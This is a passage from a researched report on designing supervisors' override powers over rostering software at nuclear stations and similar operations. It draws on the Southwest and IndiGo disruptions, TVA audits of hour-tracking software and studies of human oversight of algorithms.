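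Both men had an interest in their version, and no regulator has settled the matter. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) imposed a $140 million penalty on Southwest for failures over refunds, flight notifications and customer service. Travel Weekly's *DOT fines Southwest a record $140 million for operational meltdown* reported that, as part of the settlement, the DOT closed a separate investigation into the airline's holiday schedule. In its *Consent Order* (2025), the DOT waived the last $11 million because Southwest had spent money on its control centre, including tools that help get aircraft and crews back on schedule. By then Southwest ranked third of ten US airlines for punctuality, up from sixth in 2022, and third for completing flights, up from eighth. These rankings mostly reflect ordinary days, so they don't show how well the new tools would work in another such storm.

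Neither man suggested in his testimony that schedulers had forgotten how to build crew assignments by hand, and the number of changes is enough to explain why they fell behind. The Southwest case is therefore good evidence that manual takeover can fail when there are too many changes to handle, but not that automation had eroded schedulers' skills.

### IndiGo, 2025

Between 3 and 5 December 2025, the airline IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, stranding more than 300,000 passengers, as News On AIR (2026) reported. The cause was India's new limits on pilots' duty hours, which had been scheduled months ahead and took effect in two phases, on 1 July and 1 November. According to a government answer in the Parliament of India, the airline had clearly assured the authorities that it would comply and that it was ready for its winter schedule.

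A four-member committee set up by India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), blamed over-optimisation, inadequate preparation for the new rules, and weaknesses in software support, management and operational control. Scroll.in quotes its finding that a focus on making the most of crews and aircraft had "significantly reduced roster buffer margins". The airline had designed rosters to maximise duty periods. It relied increasingly on extended duties, swapping aircraft between flights and flying crew members as passengers to where they were needed, with little time to recover from delays.

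Such a roster is fragile because it leaves few spare hours. Suppose 100 pilots may each fly 60 hours in a fortnight, for a total of 6,000 hours, and the schedule needs 5,800. If a new rest rule cuts each pilot's usable hours by 5%, only 5,700 remain, and the airline is 100 hours short even if nobody falls ill. An airline that had scheduled 5,400 hours would still have 300 to spare, although its roster would have looked less efficient before the change.

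A controller cannot fix such a shortage by reassigning crews, because each reassignment only moves the gap to another flight. The controller needs reserve crews, fewer flights or permission to break the limits. The government told IndiGo to add reserve crews. Southwest's problem was different because it had pilots available but its schedulers could not match them to aircraft.

The software's part is harder to judge, because "deficiencies in system software support" could mean that the program applied the new rules wrongly, could not rebuild rosters quickly enough, or did not warn managers how thin their cover had become. The DGCA's penalties concentrated on management. Deccan Herald's *IndiGo fined Rs 22.2 crore by DGCA for mass flight disruptions* reports that the DGCA cautioned the chief executive about his oversight and warned the chief operating officer for failing to assess the effect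 of the winter schedule and the new rules. It also told the airline to remove the senior vice president in charge of its control centre from his current operational duties.

The DGCA fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, of which 204 million came from a daily penalty for 68 days of failing to comply with the new rules, according to The News Minute's *DGCA fines IndiGo Rs 22.2 crore over December flight disruptions*. The finding that IndiGo left too little margin is plausible and fits what happened. But the DGCA had overseen the introduction of the rules, so a committee it appointed was not well placed to judge whether the DGCA should have tested the airline's assurances.

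### Wrong hours at nuclear stations

Incident reports can't show how often rosters fail, because investigators study failures and nobody counts the storms and staff shortages that schedulers handled without trouble. Murray says that Southwest had averaged one major operational failure every 18 months since 2011, but that is a union's count for a single airline, with no comparison to airlines that used different software. The reports also can't show how many accidents people or software prevented. If a program blocks an operator from working a 17th hour, or a supervisor sends him home because he looks ill, there will probably be no incident to investigate.

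Audits of ordinary shifts avoid part of this problem, and one found the closest known plant case. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US utility with three nuclear stations, uses a program to track working hours and warn when an overtime shift would break a limit. *TVA Nuclear Maintenance Employee Time Reporting* (2022), an audit by the TVA Office of the Inspector General, compared the program's records with gate logs and payroll records for 68 of the stations' 705 maintenance employees over nine months.

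The auditors found 16 cases in which nobody had entered hours that an employee had worked. Once staff added the missing hours, the program showed that one of the cases had broken the fatigue rules. The program had applied the rules correctly to incomplete records, so a supervisor who relied on the screen would have had no reason to intervene.

One of the 68 employees sampled was affected, which implies about ten among all 705 if the sample was typical. But with only one case, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to around 50. The auditors also could not verify time employees spent outside the stations' protected areas, including telework, so they may have missed some breaches.

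The program overstated hours far more often than it understated them. It did so in 589 cases, because nobody had removed shifts when employees took paid time off. Overstated hours can make a rested employee appear unavailable to a supervisor who needs cover. In one case they led TVA to give an employee paid time off that the rules did not require. Supervisors who often find that the program has wrongly ruled people out may also start to doubt its correct results.

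Staff had to enter hours separately in the tracking program and the payroll system, and TVA was looking for a replacement that would need only one entry. In its *Nuclear Fatigue Rule* evaluation of the Sequoyah station, the TVA Office of the Inspector General found no breaches in a sample from April to September 2025, but again recommended that staff enter the hours people had worked and remove hours they had not worked. Earlier evaluations of Browns Ferry and Watts Bar had also found no breaches in their samples, though the auditors saw room for improvement in how Watts Bar tracked working hours.

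Procedures that rely on human approval can also fail. During a refuelling outage at Three Mile Island in 2007, the NRC found that the station's procedure for letting people work more than 72 hours a week did not give reasonable assurance that managers would control overtime, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *NRC Reports on Human Performance at TMI, Other Plants*.

No known NRC report traces a breach of the limits to a programming error or to a supervisor who dismissed a correct warning. Such cases may be rare, but inspections are not designed to find all of them. The *NRC Inspection Manual* tells inspectors to verify that stations calculate hours correctly, schedule work to prevent fatigue and keep each person within the limits. An inspector could find a breach through these checks without learning whether the software had warned anyone.

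## How override powers should be designed

A station that installs a hybrid rostering system has to decide who may override it, on what grounds, and how much effort an override should take. It also has to decide what the screen shows, what goes on record, who reviews the record, and what people do when the software is down. Most of the relevant evidence comes from hospitals, cockpits and government offices, and much of it is thin. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of artificial tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study what people do in real settings.

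### Wide or narrow discretion

One argument for giving supervisors wide discretion is that they may know things the records leave out, such as that an operator has been up with a sick child or that a valve now has to be turned by hand. No planner can list every such fact in advance. O'Hara and Higgins similarly argue that nuclear control rooms need people to handle events the designers of the automation did not foresee. Supervisors also have to answer for the shift, which gives them a fair claim to the power to change it.

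The case for narrow discretion is that production pressure and habit corrupt judgement. When US stations could waive limits without a safety reason, they did so mostly to get through outages, and each waiver may have looked sensible to a manager who needed to restart a reactor. Habit is a problem even without such pressure. Hospital software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a finding that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can make overriding automatic, so clinicians also miss alerts that could prevent harm. Supervisors could develop the same habit if a rostering program often overstates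 people's hours, as the Tennessee Valley Authority's did.

People can also make poor decisions when they override deliberately. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews evidence from several US jurisdictions where judges see a score for the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The judges frequently overrode recommendations to release people, which raised detention rates, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

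The judges' mistakes are more relevant to waivers than to stand-downs. Risk scores are predictions, and Green cites evidence that people are poor at deciding when to depart from them. A supervisor who approves a waiver also predicts something, that a worker will stay alert for several more hours. But a supervisor who reports that an operator is swaying on his feet, or that a qualification is missing from the records, is supplying a fact that the software lacks. Supervisors should therefore have the most discretion where they add facts or remove a risk, and the least where they add a risk.

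Green proposes sorting decisions by how much human discretion they need and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Counting hours needs little discretion, so a well-tested program can do it almost alone. Judging whether somebody is fit to work needs a lot of discretion, and a program with no data on sleep deserves little trust, so people should decide. Reassignments fall in between. Supervisors should be free to make any swap, provided the software first rechecks the hard limits for that shift and the following days.

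### Oversight in name only

A supervisor's formal power to override a roster may not protect anyone. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad advice and reject good advice, and training reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In his view, such policies give agencies false confidence in flawed algorithms and let leaders and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. A plant manager could make the same mistake by assuming that a roster is safe because a shift manager approved it.

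Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person closest to the technology who takes this blame. That person protects the technology at their own expense, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. At Three Mile Island, one of her examples, operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor because their instruments misled them about the amount of water. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters that started the accident. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems but still wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been minor.

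The human nearest to a failure is not always blamed for it. Elish's own counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its operators could not see that it had malfunctioned, and months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about the accidents. A supervisor who approves a faulty roster is more likely to be blamed than those operators were, because the supervisor had a screen to check and is named in the log.

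Green would still let people take part in decisions, but he wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the proposed oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review. A plant could adapt the first step by giving its supervisors rosters with known errors before the software goes live and counting how many of the errors they find.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) is more hopeful. It describes the evidence as mixed, cites cases in which operators caught automated errors, and sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power (the ability to change the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A shift manager in the middle of the night could fail all four. He may have nobody to replace a tired operator, use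 a screen that doesn't show how his decision will affect the next day, be short of sleep himself, and badly want a repair finished.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. If they are right, a station that gives its shift manager an inaccurate display and no spare operator has a weaker case for blaming him when something goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that responsibility without the agency to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. The four conditions come from philosophical argument, not experiment, but a station can use them to check whether its supervisors' powers are real.

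### Easy stand-downs, hard waivers

A natural compromise is to make an override easy if it removes a risk and hard if it adds one. A supervisor with reasonable doubt about someone's fitness could stand that person down at once and leave the formal assessment until afterwards. A waiver would require something like the two-step US nuclear procedure.

People override less often when it takes more effort. Penn Medicine describes a trial of alerts about prescriptions for warfarin and an antibiotic. Clinicians who received a "nearly hard stop", an alert that was very difficult to get past, did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But a review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had received a drug late, although none came to harm.

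A waiver that is hard to obtain could similarly delay an urgent repair. A US station may not skip the assessment or the approval, but it can name deputies for everyone who carries them out, so that the repair of a cooling pump, for example, does not have to wait because one person can't be reached. It can also rehearse the procedure so that the paperwork takes minutes.

A more serious weakness of the compromise is that every stand-down creates a vacancy. The crew of twelve includes six non-licensed operators, only one of whom is spare. If each of the six has an independent 2% chance of being absent or stood down on any shift, the crew will lose two or more of them on about four of the 730 twelve-hour shifts in a year. If easier stand-downs raise that chance to 4%, this will happen on about 16 shifts. On each of those shifts the supervisor has to hold somebody over or call somebody in, and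 some of those people will be close to a limit themselves.

The supervisor's temptation to overlook a tired operator is an example of what Sterz and colleagues call a role conflict. Their example is a hiring manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the strongest candidates. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. A station can reduce the conflict by having the shift manager decide who is unfit and an on-call planner find the replacement.

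That division of work saves the shift manager some phone calls but does not provide another operator. Filling a reserve post around the clock takes four people working 42 hours a week each, before allowing for leave and training. Keeping someone on standby at home would cost less, but they might not arrive within two hours. Without some reserve, the supervisor's power to stand people down is weak, even if the override is easy to use.

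When standing down one operator would push another over a limit, the software should show both operators' hours together. Replacing an operator who slept badly with one in his 17th hour of work could make the shift less safe. The supervisor might do better to postpone a job, or give the tired operator simpler work beside a colleague until relief arrives. The supervisor should be able to record that someone is unfit before finding a replacement, because otherwise the assessment would depend on whether anyone else was available.

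### Reasons, records and reviewers

People who must give a reason for every override can enter worthless ones. *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems* reviews systems in which prescribers record what a drug is for. In one study, the researchers suspected that some prescribers had typed nonsense, and prescribers described this as a workaround to get through the antimicrobial approval system.

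Picking a reason from a menu is quicker than typing one but can produce less accurate records. In another study from the same review, the odds of an accurate entry were about a quarter as high when prescribers picked from a list as when they typed. A supervisor in a hurry could likewise choose "operational need" whatever the real reason.

People may take more care if colleagues will read what they write. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes a pilot trial in which doctors who prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic had to type a justification that other clinicians could see. If they left it blank, the patient's record would state that they had given none. According to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, the pilot found no significant effect, but a larger trial with the same methods cut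 inappropriate prescribing by seven percentage points.

That result supports requiring a written, visible reason for waivers, where the aim is to discourage weak requests, but it also counts against requiring one for stand-downs. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after overriding a system may leave an output alone if they think they have no good explanation. A supervisor may be right that an operator looks unwell without being able to say why. The log for a stand-down should therefore require only the name and the time, and whoever assesses the operator's fitness can add the findings later.

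For every override, the software should also save what was on the screen, including any warnings and the time of the last update to the records. Otherwise an inspector who finds a breach cannot tell whether the supervisor dismissed a correct warning or never received one.

Gaube and colleagues separate oversight into three layers, which suggest who should review these records. Real-time oversight means correcting individual outputs, as the shift manager does. Systemic oversight means looking for patterns over weeks and changing the system, which would suit the planner and whoever maintains the software. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal duties, which would fall to the station's compliance staff and outside inspectors.

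Suppose three shift managers keep adding a second firefighter on Thursdays because contractors do welding that day. The planner should add that requirement to the software, since Green argues that an algorithm that ignores something essential should be corrected rather than repeatedly overridden by people. The planner should also review a sample of rosters that nobody changed, because errors that supervisors missed will not appear in the override log.

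Managers should not use the number of overrides to appraise supervisors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding not harm a person's career through a measure of throughput. If a refinery rewards its supervisors for keeping overtime low, each stand-down that leads to a callout counts against the supervisor who ordered it, even if company policy encourages stand-downs.

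### A sickness call at 02:00

Finn holds the safe-shutdown post on Thursday's night shift, which runs from 19:00 to 07:00. At 02:00 on Friday he calls the control room to say that he is vomiting and has to go home. The crew has no spare, and the station has two hours to restore its minimum staffing, so a qualified replacement must arrive by 04:00 and stay until 07:00. Three qualified people are at home.

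| | Gita | Hugo | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey | 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Last worked | Day shifts on Wednesday and Thursday, until 19:00 | Monday | Tuesday morning |
| Next shifts | Monday | Day shifts on Friday and Saturday, 07:00 to 19:00 | Night shift on Friday, from 19:00 |
| Limits if she or he starts at 04:00 | Only nine hours' break, and 27 hours in 48 | Within the limits on Friday, with 15 hours' work by 19:00 | Within the limits |
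| Effect on later shifts | None | Reaches 26 hours in 48 at 18:00 on Saturday | Only 12 hours off before a full night shift |

The choice is between Hugo and Ines, because Gita would need a waiver of two limits, which the shift manager could hardly justify while the other two can lawfully come in.

Suppose the software recommends only the lawful candidate with the shortest journey. The shift manager rings Hugo, who arrives at 04:00. This seems to solve the problem, but on Saturday another supervisor loses Hugo an hour before his shift ends. If the manager had asked Hugo to come immediately, he would have started at about 02:30 and also reached the 16-hour limit on Friday evening.

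A better program would look ahead and select Ines. But when the shift manager calls her, she says she got home from a long drive at midnight and has barely slept. He now has to reject the only name on the screen and ask the software for another.

Because he can see all three options, he can reconsider Hugo and check the warning about Saturday. He also sees that Friday's day crew has a qualified spare. He asks Hugo to work from 04:00 to 16:00 and leaves a note for the day supervisor to put the spare in the post until 19:00. Hugo then works 12 hours on each day and nobody needs a waiver, though the day crew has no spare for three hours. A program that gives only one answer could also find this solution, but only if its designers had allowed it to split a shift.

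Comparing the options takes a few minutes, and the shift manager has 50 minutes to decide, because Ines can leave home as late as 02:50 and still arrive in time. If he had only seconds, a single name would be more useful.

#### What pilots did with a similar choice

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence on which screen works better. In its experiment, 32 professional airline pilots had to choose another airport when they could not land at their destination. Eight had a system that recommended airports, eight had one that highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but made no recommendations, eight had both, and eight had only the basic information.

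In one scenario the system favoured Hanover, but it had no data on air traffic, and Hanover was nearly full. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering traffic.

| Help from the system | Pilots who overlooked the traffic |
|---|---|
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous highlights | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |
| Neither | 1 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and no help was statistically significant, and groups of eight are too small to rank the three kinds of help. Still, two of the three pilots who set the recommendations aside and thought for themselves did consider the traffic. Like the traffic, Ines's lost sleep matters to the decision, and the software has no record of it.

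Highlights can mislead people too. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, and many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe. A roster screen should therefore reserve red for hard limits and describe everything else in words, such as "must leave at 18:00 on Saturday".

Recommendations alone did not make pilots faster than highlights alone. When a passenger needed urgent medical help, pilots with both recommendations and highlights decided 82 seconds sooner on average than pilots with only recommendations, though that gap could be due to chance. Many of them had already planned where to land in an emergency. A rostering program could offer similar help by showing the shift manager at 19:00 who could replace each person in a critical post, so that he would already know about Hugo and Ines at 02:00.

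The evidence favours listing the options with their consequences and giving a recommendation only on request. A station should still test its own screen on cases like Finn's before relying on it. Layton and colleagues failed to predict what pilots would do on the first flight of their experiment, and concluded that designers need to work through detailed scenarios and then test with real users.

### When the software is down

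Southwest's schedulers turned to pencil and paper only after they had lost track of their crews. A plant can avoid losing track of its staff by printing a sheet at every handover with each person's post, qualifications, phone number, recent hours and next shift. If the sheet prints automatically, the only work is checking it against the people present, which takes perhaps five minutes. The sheet should also list people at home who could fill critical posts, since somebody may fall ill while the software is down.

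The supervisor also needs rules he can apply without a computer. For people who stay on the same 12-hour shift, a station could allow no more than 12 hours' work in any 24 and no more than six shifts in any seven days. Anyone who follows both rules stays within the US limits of 16, 26 and 72 hours. One day off between two shifts also gives a 36-hour break, which satisfies the 34-hour rule. These rules are stricter than the law on any single day, but working six shifts every week would eventually exceed the 54-hour average, so they suit a computer failure that lasts days, not weeks.

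The paper rules would exclude some lawful replacements, including Hugo if he worked from 04:00 to 19:00. The supervisor could still use him by working out the legal limits by hand and having a second person check the calculation. A software failure alone should never justify a waiver, because it doesn't make anyone less tired. Once the program is running again, somebody must enter every change from the paper sheet before anyone relies on the screen.

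Software can also fail without stopping, for instance if it no longer receives hours from the site gates. The screen should show when each data source last updated, and the supervisor should switch to the paper procedure if the records are too old.

### Keeping supervisors ready

None of these measures counts as tested for plant rosters. "Borrowed" means the evidence comes from another field, and "proposed" means the measure is supported by reasoning from other evidence. The time costs are rough estimates.

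| Measure | Standing | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Build one week's roster by hand each quarter | Borrowed | At least 8 hours a year for each person who practises |
| Name a replacement before seeing the software's list | Borrowed | About a minute per sick call |
| Discuss cover in the crew briefing | Proposed | 2 minutes per shift, or 292 person-hours a year for crews of twelve |
| Rehearse a software failure each quarter | Proposed | 2 hours a year for each shift manager |
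| Find planted errors in practice rosters | Borrowed | 2 hours a year for each supervisor or planner |

The estimate for building rosters by hand assumes about two hours for each week's roster, as it took in Suita before the software was introduced. A plant with night shifts would probably need longer. The closest evidence for practising this task by hand is the limited support that O'Hara and Higgins found for adaptive automation as an aid to recovering from failures. If shift managers must rebuild a roster at night, they need this practice as much as the planner does. The software should check any roster built by hand before anyone works it.

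Planners could also keep part of the rostering permanently. *Efficient generation of rotating workforce schedules* (Musliu, Gärtner and Slany, 2000) describes software that builds a repeating roster in four steps. The planner first chooses how many days people work in a row, then picks an arrangement of working days and days off from those with the best weekends. Next, the software lists the possible sequences of day, evening and night shifts, and the planner can strike out any that look too tiring. Finally, the software assigns the sequences so that every shift has enough staff. The algorithms became part of a commercial product, but the study measured how well they found rosters, not what planners learned from making the choices.

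Asking supervisors to predict the answer before they see it has better support. Both Green and Sterz and colleagues cite experiments in which people used a computer's advice better if they had to think about the case first, although Sterz and colleagues note that people like such systems less. In Finn's case, the shift manager would type a name before the list appeared. For a monthly roster, he could write down the three shifts he expects to be thinnest and compare them with the software's count. The station could also keep those predictions to see whether its supervisors were losing touch with their crews. He should be able to skip this step when an alarm is sounding.

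The briefing needs only one extra question: who would take over if a particular person went home? If the shift manager had asked that about Finn at 19:00, somebody might have mentioned that Ines was driving back that night. The question takes the whole crew two minutes on each of the year's 730 shifts, which adds up to more staff time than any other measure in the table. Discussing it only with the unit supervisor would save time, but the shift manager would then miss what the rest of the crew knows.

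In a software-failure drill, the shift manager would have 20 minutes to produce a lawful crew using the printed sheet, with two people absent. An assessor could check whether the manager had filled every post, kept within the limits and noticed the effects on the next day. The drill should use a copy of the roster so that a mistake does not send the wrong person to work.

Research on other automated systems supports practice with planted errors. Sterz and colleagues report that people who met errors in training on such systems could become better at spotting them later. The planted errors should resemble those that real rostering systems make, such as a missing holdover, an expired qualification or a training day entered against the wrong name. Some practice rosters should contain no errors, or supervisors will learn that they can pass by rejecting every one.
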